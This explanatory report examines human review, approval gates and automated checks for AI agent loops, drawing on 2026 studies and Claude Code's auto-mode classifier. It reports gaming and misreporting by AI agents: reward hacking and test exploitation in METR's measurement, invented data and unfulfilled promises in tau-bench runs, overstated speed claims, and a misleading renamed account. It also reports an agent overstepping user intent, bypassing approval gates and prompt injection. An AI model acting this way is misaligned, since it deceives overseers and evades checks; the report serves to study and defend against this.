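Human review can also overturn a favourable verdict on a research paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model usage. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the resulting papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, one scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

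Most of the automatic reviewers had also been negative. The agents' own model judge never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, though its usual verdict, "weak reject", was milder than the human verdicts. But an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. A loop that stopped at the first acceptance from any reviewer would have submitted those drafts.

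The original authors identified which faults were fatal. The automatic reviews had included many of the same faults, such as hand-picked test data, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. The agents also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a simple script could have detected.

The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also too few to show how good the model judge was, because it might have rejected a good paper as well. Human reviewers are not entirely consistent either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

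A passing grade can also hide cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that the model had repeatedly exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

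| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR identified the cheating attempts itself, but its post does not explain how much of the detection people did and how much software did. Any cheating it missed would still count as success in the 11.3-hour estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The wording of the tasks may also have affected how often the model cheated. This is a reason for someone running a loop to read some of the most impressive passing runs, since a model that solves a task far beyond its usual range may have found the answer key.

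An agent can reach the right final result without cheating and still break rules along the way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) checked whether agents in successful runs on tau-bench's airline and retail tasks had followed the company's policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what they claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed at least one of these checks, depending on the model and the type of task. GPT-5 had the lowest failure rate and Mistral-Large-3 the highest.

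Counting only the successful runs that broke no condition changed the ranking of the models. In retail, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 68% to 16%, and Kimi-K2-Thinking's fell from 61% to 27%. Mistral-Large-3 often miscalculated refunds or invented flight details. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action after the customer had confirmed it, then never carried it out.

A model judge, also GPT-5, identified these violations by comparing each transcript with the written policy and the reference answer. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases it had flagged and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95% of them. This is much better than Advani's judges did, but the two results measure different things, because Cao and colleagues checked whether the flagged violations were real, not how many the judge had missed. Their method also treats all violations equally, so a slightly wrong description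 of a refund rule disqualifies a run just as an unauthorized refund does.

None of these cases appear in Advani's figures, and checking only the world state would miss most of them. In the shop, an agent might fix the discount correctly but place three orders from a real customer's account to reproduce the bug. The tests pass and the code change looks fine, but the transcript shows the orders.

### Faults that reach users despite a merge

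People also accept work that turns out to be faulty. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 changes in which coding agents tried to make open-source software faster. Maintainers had merged 57% of those that were no longer open. The team then ran the software before and after each of 30 merged changes that included tests.

Of the 30 changes, 18 delivered the improvement by the team's criterion, and three improved speed by less than the agent had claimed. The other nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the software did on inputs the tests did not cover. An existing test suite is unlikely to catch either fault, because a slow program can still return the right answer and the tests don't include the affected inputs.

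Reviewers can look at the evidence for a change without checking it. In one case, Devin rewrote a function in the scheduling software Cal.com and reported that its running time had fallen from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. It added a test that allowed two seconds. A maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second, which would still be more than ten times the running time Devin had claimed. Another maintainer approved the change, and the project merged it 1.1 hours after it arrived, but nobody reported repeating the measurement.

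In another project, Copilot cut a program's loading time from about 170 milliseconds to 13 by postponing some slow imports until the first INIT command. A maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so every user would still have to wait, only slightly later. The figures may have been accurate, but they left out this later wait, and someone who knew how people used the program could see that the change was not worth making.

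Many agent changes had no independent reviewer, so the nine disappointing changes do not show how often an attentive reviewer misses a fault. Among the repositories that accepted more than 91% of agent pull requests, 97% of the merged Codex changes had no third-party review. Qi and colleagues also found that projects accepted 37% of changes from agents new to them and 70% from agents with at least 20 changes already merged there. They found no link between acceptance and the kind of tests an agent supplied. Trust in an agent with a good record may be partly justified, but the record does not show whether the agent's next change makes the software faster.

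The rejected changes don't seem to have included many real improvements either. When Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 of them, only six of the claimed gains held up. This was a small pilot, though, with three runs each and mostly using test cases that an agent had built.

Software can detect some faults that reviewers let through. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that some merged changes had triggered new warnings from the security scanner Bandit, with no visible discussion of security. The loop can run the scanner before review and attach its output to the change, though a warning may be harmless.

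### Turning a reviewer's findings into better checks

A review is more useful if it improves the next run as well as determining whether to merge one pull request. In AgentV, reviewers label each piece of work as acceptable, in need of improvement, incorrect or flaky, and comment separately on each grader.

In the shop, the developer could start with the customer's bug report and try to reproduce the fault in the repaired version. The developer would then read the code change, the transcript and, last, the agent's summary. Reading the summary last makes a confident one less likely to influence the developer's verdict. The first four rows of the table below correspond to signals on AgentV's list, and the last covers the procedural faults that Cao and colleagues found.

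| What the reviewer notices | Example in the shop | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The score and the behaviour disagree | The tests pass, but the discount still counts twice if the customer pays with a gift voucher | Add a voucher order to the tests |
| A check passes because of a coincidental match | The check finds "€45" in an advertisement, not in the order total | Read the total from the order record |
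| Quality falls while the scores hold | Recent fixes work, but customers now see long technical error messages | Give a model judge examples of good and bad messages, and compare its verdicts with a person's |
| Results vary between runs | The same fix passes twice and fails once | Find out whether the fix, the test or leftover files cause the difference, and withhold a pass until then |
| The result is right but the procedure was wrong | The agent tested its fix from a real customer's account | Restrict the agent to test accounts and search the order log for violations |

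Once the revised grader passes its trials, which now include the faulty fix, the developer can run it on everything the loop accepted in the past month. If two older fixes now fail, someone needs to review them, because customers may already be using them.

In FrontierCode, Cognition turned some of maintainers' objections into automated checks. To catch a new test that proves nothing, the benchmark runs the agent's test on the original, broken software, where it must fail. To prevent unrelated edits, it limits which files the agent may change or how many lines it may add. Because not every objection should block a merge, Lu and colleagues let maintainers mark lesser matters, such as readability, as conditions that lower the score without failing the work.

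None of this is possible if the reviewer rejects work without giving a reason. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason in 61% of the rejections they studied. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers had closed most of the pull requests they identified as AI slop without comment or review. An unpaid maintainer has no duty to explain a rejection to a stranger's agent, but a company reviewing its own loop can require its reviewers to give a one-sentence reason, preferably with the steps that reproduce the fault. For objections about quality, METR's baseline is a good reason to ask a second person whether they agree before making the grader stricter for every future task.

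### How many passes to sample

If the loop accepts far more work than people can review, a random sample can limit how much of it is likely to be bad. Let *p* be the share of bad work among everything the grader has passed. If the developer reviews *n* randomly chosen passes and recognizes every bad one, the chance of finding none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 0.05 and take logarithms of both sides:

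*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If all *n* sampled passes are clean, the bad share is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a higher share would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time.

The table shows the exact formula's results for several sample sizes, assuming ten minutes per review. The last column gives the results if the reviewer recognizes only half of the bad work.

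| Clean passes reviewed | Time needed | Highest likely bad share | The same, if the reviewer misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Nearly 2 hours | 24% | 48% |
| 30 | 5 hours | 10% | 19% |
| 60 | 10 hours | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 50 hours | 1% | 2% |

So even if one morning's review at the shop finds no faults, almost a quarter of the loop's accepted work could still be bad. The developer would need to review about six nights' worth of pull requests without finding a fault to lower the limit to 5%, and about four weeks' worth to lower it to 1%. The last column matters because reviewers miss faults, and their attention may decline as the workload grows.

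Each bad pass found raises the highest likely share of bad passes, which is about 8% with one among 60 results and about 10% with two. After fixing the grader, the developer should not discard the bad result and report the other 59 as a clean sample. Changing the grader, the model or its instructions creates a different loop, so the count has to start again.

The limit also applies only to the kind of work the sample represents. If one in ten fixes affects payments, a random sample of 60 will contain about six payment fixes. Even if all six are clean, up to 39% of all payment fixes could still be bad. Since a payment error costs more than a misplaced button, the shop could review every payment fix and sample the rest.

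Reviewing the most suspicious runs first, as Advani recommends, will usually find more faults per hour. But the developer cannot use those runs to estimate the share of all runs that are bad, because they are not typical. The shop could spend most of its review time on suspicious runs and also review a smaller random sample for the estimate.

The share of passed results that are bad also differs from the grader's catch rate, which is the share of bad results it rejects. Suppose the agent produces 100 results and the grader correctly rejects 20 bad ones. If 5% of the other 80 are bad, the grader has missed four bad results and caught 20 of 24, a catch rate of about 83%. If the agent had produced only four bad results and the grader had passed them all, about 4% of the passed results would be bad, but the catch rate would be zero.

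## Deciding where a person must approve

The shop's developer can sample passed work to estimate how many bad changes get through, but only after the fact. That may be acceptable for a misplaced button. If the agent can also issue refunds, someone may need to approve each refund before the money leaves. Each approval takes someone's time and can delay the loop, so the shop has to choose which actions require one.

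### Four criteria for a human gate

Whether a person must approve an action depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, whether anyone can undo it, how reliable the automated check is, and whether a person could judge the action from what the approval screen shows. The last criterion is easy to overlook. A developer who sees only "Run migrate_orders.py?" can't tell whether the script is harmless, so asking for approval adds delay but little protection.

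A rough calculation can combine the four. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is bad, *c* the automated check's catch rate, and *h* the share of the remaining bad actions that the approver would recognize. Let *L* be the loss from a bad action, after any undo, and *k* the cost of one approval, including the delay. The gate is worth having if

*p*(1 − *c*)*hL* > *k*

Suppose 2% of the agent's proposed refunds are wrong, the check catches half of those, and the approver would recognize 80% of the rest. If a wrong refund costs €500, each approval saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 × €500 = €4. Two minutes of a developer's time at €45 an hour costs €1.50, so the gate saves more than it costs. If the screen shows so little that the approver would recognize only 10% of the wrong refunds, the saving drops to €0.50. The shop should then improve the screen before relying on the gate.

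Averages are a poor guide to rare disasters, such as an agent deleting every order, because nobody can estimate *p* well enough to show that the risk is acceptable. An action that could do this should wait for a person's approval whatever the formula gives, or the agent should be unable to take it. The software developer Holloran (2026) suggests in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* that if every tool seems to need an approval gate, the agent probably has more access than its job requires. In that case, narrowing its access is better than adding approval prompts.

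### Recoverability and verifier strength

A team can measure how reliable a check is and how well an undo works. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) propose a way to measure both, based on a platform at the software company Uniphore that repairs its own agents. The platform reads an agent's transcripts and works out a change to the agent's prompt, tool definitions, skills (reusable instructions) or model weights. An automated check then decides whether to release the change. Wang and Qi wanted to know which changes could go live without a person's approval.

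Verifier strength, σ, is the agreement between the check and a trusted reference check on the same set of runs. Wang and Qi measure it with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let *TP* be the number of good runs that the check passes, *TN* the bad runs it fails, *FP* the bad runs it passes, and *FN* the good runs it fails. Then

σ = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

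Perfect agreement scores 1 and complete disagreement scores −1. As with Cohen's kappa, a check that always gives the same verdict scores 0, no matter how accurate it is.

Recoverability describes how cheaply the platform can reverse a bad change, and it has three parts:

- Re-approval is whether the undo needs a new verdict from the check. If the platform kept the old version, it can simply write it back. Otherwise something has to create the undo from scratch, and the result must pass the check like any other change.
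- Restoration fidelity is the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the change.
- Blast radius is the share of test tasks whose outcome differed while the change was live.

Agents vary from run to run, so Wang and Qi also measured fidelity and blast radius without making any change, and counted only differences larger than this background variation.

Under their rule, a change may go live without a person's approval only if the platform has kept the old version and σ is above a set minimum. If nobody has measured σ, the platform blocks the change and records why, so a person can see what is waiting.

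One of the platform's checks shows why σ needs measuring. Before training a model, the platform used a model judge to score the diversity of the training data. The judge was supposed to lower the score if a few tasks supplied most of the examples. Wang and Qi gave it training sets built from three tasks, in which the most common task supplied between 33% and 83% of the examples. The judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, the same score as when they removed every mention of the imbalance from its prompt.

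In 9 of the 37 configurations tested, the score stayed the same at every level of imbalance, with no error message. All nine used the smallest of three judge models. Both larger models responded to the imbalance on identical inputs. When the small model was explicitly told to give at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, it did so in all 30 matched runs, compared with none under the original wording.

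Wang and Qi recommend repeating the deletion test whenever the judge's model, prompt or request format changes, and testing the settings the judge depends on. At Uniphore, an internal gateway had been dropping a required output format from requests without reporting it.

They then measured σ for a model judge on 80 airline runs from tau2-bench, using the benchmark's own grader as the reference. The judge passed 30 of the 38 good runs and 4 of the 42 bad ones, so

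σ = (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) ≈ 0.70

All four false passes came from repeated attempts at one task, so the plausible range is wide, from 0.36 to 1.00. The figure also depends on the reference, tau2-bench's grader, which Zhang and colleagues found passes some incomplete work. Even a σ of 1 would therefore only mean that the judge makes the same mistakes as the grader.

To test whether weaker checks choose worse changes, Wang and Qi randomly reversed some of the reference verdicts. With σ near zero, the chosen change solved 6.7 percentage points fewer test tasks than the one a perfect check would have chosen. But with only 20 test tasks, the trend toward worse choices could be due to chance, and it did not appear in the retail tasks. Wang and Qi estimate that a conclusive test would need about 220 tasks.

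The results on recoverability are clearer. After Wang and Qi restored a saved prompt, 95% of the test tasks had the same outcome as before the change, which matched the background level. They then hid the old prompt and had a model try to undo the change. The figures for its three attempts were 75%, 83% and 90%, against a background level of 98% for the tasks in that test.

Three approved changes altered the outcomes of 24%, 28% and 24% of 50 tasks while they were live, compared with 8% that differed when nothing had changed. Across the three, 18 outcomes went from failure to success and 20 from success to failure, so the average success rate barely moved. Anyone watching only the average would have missed the effect.

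### Why the weaker of the two sets the limit

Verifier strength and recoverability protect against different failures, so neither can make up for a lack of the other. A strong check still passes some bad changes, and the damage is permanent if nobody can undo them. An easy undo is little help when the check is worthless, because nothing shows when to use it and the loop could replace one bad version with another all night.

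Wang and Qi therefore limit how far a loop can run unattended by whichever is weaker, the automated check or the ability to undo a change. On their platform, changes to prompts, tool definitions and skills can go live without human approval. Changes to model weights need approval, even though the platform keeps the old weights, because the check is a model judge of the kind that failed. If the platform didn't keep the old weights, these changes would need approval however good the check was.

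An undo offers no protection if it has to pass the same faulty check as the original action. Suppose the shop's agent rewrites the template for delivery emails, and the shop doesn't keep the old one. The model judge checks tone and spelling but not the delivery date, so it passes a template with the wrong date. It won't flag the mistake later either, so nothing in the loop triggers an undo. If a customer complains and the agent writes a replacement, the judge will pass it whether or not the date is right. A judge that wrongly rejects good templates could block a correct replacement and leave the bad one in use.

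Even a sound check doesn't guarantee that a bad change can be undone. In Wang and Qi's experiment, the check was the benchmark's own grader, and it rejected all three undos the model wrote, so the bad change would have stayed live. Saving the old template before the first edit avoids this problem, as long as the developer can restore it without the judge's approval.

The rule has had little testing. It comes from one platform, and prompt changes are the only kind of change Wang and Qi tested from start to finish. They couldn't set a minimum σ that would suit other platforms, and they didn't measure whether human approvers catch more mistakes than the judge. They note that σ treats false passes and false rejections alike, although only false passes let harm through. Where the harm could be serious, they suggest a separate limit on false passes. Showing that a check passes no more than 5% of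 bad work requires testing it on about 59 different bad tasks and having it reject them all.

### What an undo leaves behind

Restoring an agent's files doesn't reverse what it has done elsewhere. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

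Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These counts are approximate because they come from a language model's classification of the runs. They also cite earlier work showing that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments.

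The shop should therefore treat an action as reversible only if undoing it puts everything back as it was and nobody is likely to have acted on the mistake in the meantime. A wrong sentence on a help page may still meet this test after ten minutes, but a wrong bank account number doesn't, because a customer may already have sent money there.

### Plans, single actions, results or samples

Having a person approve plans can help because mistakes tend to start early. In the 95 failed runs, the median first fault appeared 18% of the way through. In 37 of them, it arose while an agent was setting the scope or choosing what to do, rather than carrying it out. One approval can also cover dozens of actions. But approvers can only catch faults that are visible in the plan, and "ask Alex Turner where the code is" would have looked fine to any of them. Plan approval is therefore most useful when the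 main risk is a wrong direction, such as rewriting the payment code to fix a display fault.

When a person approves each action separately, they see exactly what is about to happen. This suits refunds, deletions and messages to customers, where a single step can do damage and the amount or recipient is easy to check. It is less useful for a long series of commands that are harmless individually but harmful together.

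An approver who reviews the finished result can see the code change and the test output together. Review after the run is also easier to test. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a team can then compare many review policies on the same saved runs. An approval during the run changes what the agent does next, so each policy needs new runs. But review after the run comes too late to prevent any harm the agent did along the way.

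Reviewing only a sample takes the least time. Because work goes ahead before the review, sampling suits tasks where the shop can tolerate a few mistakes and correct them later, which rules out refunds.

### Ten actions in the bug-fixing loop

The shop could sort the agent's actions into four groups. Actions in the first group run freely and are only logged. Those in the second also run, but they can be undone because the loop saves the old version first and the developer has tested restoring it. In the third group, results wait until somebody reviews the whole batch, while the loop carries on with other reports. Actions in the fourth group stop at a human gate until a person approves them.

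| Action | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a bug report and search the code | Run freely | A misunderstanding changes nothing, and later checks may catch it |
| Run the tests on a copy of the shop with no customer data | Run freely | The worst likely outcome is wasted computing time |
| Edit code on a separate branch | Run with undo | The version history keeps the old code, and customers don't use the branch |
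| Close a bug report as a duplicate | Run with undo | Anyone can reopen it, and the morning summary lists every closed report |
| Correct a spelling mistake on a help page | Run with undo | A mistake does little harm, and the old page is one click away |
| Propose a fix for a misplaced button | Batch for later review | Nothing reaches customers overnight, and a person can judge ten such fixes together |
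| Draft a reply to the customer who reported the bug | Batch for later review | Nobody can take back a sent email, but the reply can wait until morning |
| Change an existing test | Stop for a person | The agent would be changing the check that decides whether its own work passes |
| Release new payment code | Stop for a person | A mistake could affect every order before anyone noticed it |
| Refund a customer | Stop for a person | The money may be hard to recover, and the amount is easy to check |

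Holloran's scheme is similar but has three levels. He would always require approval for irreversible or external actions, and let minor, reversible ones run with a log. Reversible actions that other people can see would need approval only if they pass some threshold, for example by making a bulk change or emailing a new recipient.

The type of review should depend on the particular action rather than the tool. The same page editor can correct a spelling mistake or change the returns policy, and the policy change should wait for a person to approve it. The developer should also update the table as evidence comes in. If the loop often closes genuine bug reports as duplicates, the developer should move closing reports to the morning batch.

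### How an approval works and how it can fail

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a developer can mark a tool, such as one that issues refunds, as needing approval. According to Holloran, when the agent calls that tool, the program pauses before running it and returns the pending request with a saved state of the run. Once somebody approves or rejects the request, the program resumes from that state. The developer can also supply a function that determines which calls need approval. Vercel's AI SDK has a similar option.

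The approval gate has to be in the program that runs the tools. An instruction in the prompt, such as "ask before issuing refunds", isn't enough because the model may ignore it, or an attacker may trick the model into ignoring it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes listing an application's permissions and human checkpoints in a specification that the surrounding software enforces, so that they don't depend on the agent to follow them. Such a gate can still fail if the agent has a way around it. For example, if the shop's agent also has the password for the payment provider, it can issue a refund from the command line without calling the gated tool.

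The approver should see the exact request and its effect, calculated by ordinary code. An agent's summary such as "I'm refunding the customer for the damaged lamp" sounds reasonable whether the amount is €94 or €940. Holloran recommends showing the amount, the order total and the recipient side by side, so that a refund of ten times the price stands out. For a code change, the approver should see the diff. An attacker who has hidden instructions in a customer's message could make the summary sound convincing, but can't easily change figures that the program reads from the order record.

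Approval must also apply only to the request that the person saw. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent rewrites its request when it retries, so the retry may differ from the original. The shop's program should therefore store the approved request and run the stored version. If the amount, the recipient or the order has changed in the meantime, the approval should lapse. An approved pull request needs the same protection, because the agent could add another commit between the approval and the merge.

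The same approval could also trigger two payments, for example after a double click or a crash. Holloran recommends giving each request an identifier and refusing to run the same request twice. He also advises checking permissions again at payment. Otherwise, an employee who isn't allowed to issue a $5,000 refund could approve one for the agent.

If nobody answers by a deadline, the loop should treat the request as rejected. It also shouldn't go ahead when the approval service is down. Similarly, on Wang and Qi's platform, a change doesn't go live if its evaluation fails or can't run. In the shop, the loop could record the refund request as expired and move on to the next report. An approval that arrives the next day should not revive the old request, because a colleague may have refunded the customer by then. If a person rejects a request, Holloran suggests giving the agent a short reason,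 such as "amount exceeds order total", so that it can correct the request instead of repeating it.

Finally, the loop has to confirm that the approved action took effect. As with the delivery emails, an "accepted" reply from the provider is not enough, so a world-state check would look for exactly one completed refund of €94 on that order. The log should keep this result with the approved request, the approver's name and the time. If the refund fails, the agent shouldn't try another amount or account under the old approval.

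### How much human review deployed systems use

Many deployed agents have worked under much closer supervision than the shop's overnight loop. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% reported that their agent took at most ten steps (the body of the paper gives "fewer than 10") before a person intervened, and 47% reported fewer than five.

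The paper also reports that 74% of systems depend primarily on human evaluation. Only 31 people answered that question, and they could choose several methods, so the figure shows how many used human evaluation, but not whether it was their main method. Model judges were used by 52%. The human evaluation could also take place during development, so it didn't always mean that a person had to approve the agent's work.

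In 20 interviews, Pan and colleagues found that teams often limited what an agent could do instead of approving each step. One agent investigated faults in live systems but could only write reports for engineers. All the interviewed teams with model judges also used human review. Experts checked the answers that the judge scored with low confidence and a random share of those it scored with high confidence. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, so the results may not represent current practice.

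Companies can also require a person's approval for access to a system. After a brief disruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to its live production systems. Amazon blamed the disruption on misconfigured permissions, which it says could have occurred with or without AI.

Sending a person only the results an agent doubts works if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, tested this on clinical audits. In these audits, an agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether a CT scan was followed by kidney injury, and states how confident it is. Their READY method accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The team chose each agent's threshold on 375 cases and tested it on another 375.

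Let *u* be the share of answers accepted without review, *a* the share of those that are correct, and *v* the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. The reliability of the whole system is

*R* = *ua* + (1 − *u*)*v*

Without review, GPT-5.4 was correct on 72.8% of the first 375 cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the whole system was at least 76% reliable, GPT-5.4's policy sent 39.2% of cases to a reviewer and Sonnet 5's sent 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. The published figures imply that about 84% of its unreviewed answers were correct, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and its policy had to send every case to a reviewer.

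The weak point is *v*, the reviewers' accuracy, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed to be 90%. The cases sent for review may be harder than average, which would make this optimistic. To meet the 76% target, GPT-5.4's policy needs reviewers to be right at least 80.5% of the time, so it would just miss at 80%. Sonnet 5's policy needs only 67.7%. The target is also modest, since it allows almost a quarter of the audits to be wrong. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, no threshold could raise reliability above 90%.

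### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Some organizations will also have a legal duty to provide human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust the output too much. The article does not require a person to approve every action. For most remote biometric identification, however, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

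These duties don't apply yet. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives the original date of 2 August 2026, but an amendment has since postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into certain regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. The shop's bug-fixing loop would probably not count as high-risk.

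Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that the literature often calls for human oversight without specifying who should review the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. The shop's refund gate needs all three, even though the law may not require them. The shop could name the developer on duty as the approver, show that person the order record beside the exact request, and make a refusal final unless the agent submits a new request.

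## Keeping human approval effective as the number of requests grows

The developer on duty at the shop may check the day's first refund request against the order record, then approve the fortieth without reading it. Both approvals look the same in the log. To find out whether the developer is still reading the requests, the shop would have to send one that should be rejected. Anthropic tested more than a thousand people this way before it changed how Claude Code asks for permission.

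### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change, including an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving the command did no damage, because the swap changed only what the tester saw.

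The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

The classifier is a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it does not see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the output of tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, they missed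 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who tells the agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the run has no interface for asking, Claude Code ends it, so the owner of an overnight loop should check for runs that stopped this way.

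Anthropic also found that in ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts. This does not prove that they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, but users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want. The settings data are clearer evidence of a gap in review, because permission checks catch nothing while they are off. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

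Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database.

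### Objections to the study

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results supported a change it wanted to make. The article also does not state how many different dangerous commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, the 1,053 sessions amount to far fewer separate tests of the classifier.

The testers weren't working on their own code. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read a command than a tester in a disposable environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so the bias could be in either direction.

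Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly would tend to get through more prompts before the swap, so they would make up more of the late group, and the rate would drop even if nobody's attention had declined. Fatigue is still a likely cause. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings they had seen repeatedly.

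The comparison of flagged sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest systems. The safety pipeline may also flag the two modes differently, and a model assigned the severity grades. The gap between 6.3% and 2.4% is consistent with auto mode being protective but does not establish that it is.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with no permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

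Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's article, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of the claims about hidden instructions. Later publications have added little direct evidence. Anthropic's 22 October update extended auto mode to more of its apps but included no new measurements. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), also from October, reports that no study had looked at how developers decide on individual permission requests from coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may therefore have moved some of their attention from single prompts to the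 run as a whole.

The 13.6% is a reasonable estimate of what people catch when they click through routine prompts with little at stake. People can notice more than that. METR's maintainers, who reviewed whole changes to projects they knew, found many faults that the tests had missed. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and in its earlier article it called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". In the shop, the classifier could take over the prompts for shell commands, while a person continued to approve refunds and new payment code.

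### Why the testers added so little to the classifier

A loop could also use both checks and block a command if either the person or the classifier rejected it. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest of this table follows from those two figures and the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
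|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is six more than the classifier alone. If their errors had been independent, the combined rate would have been

1 − (1 − 0.136)(1 − 0.890) ≈ 0.905

or about ten commands more. The shortfall arises because the testers were worst where the loop needed them most. They stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier caught (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). Chance would rarely produce such a gap if every command were different. If the study reused a few commands, though, one that looked harmless to everybody could account for most of it.

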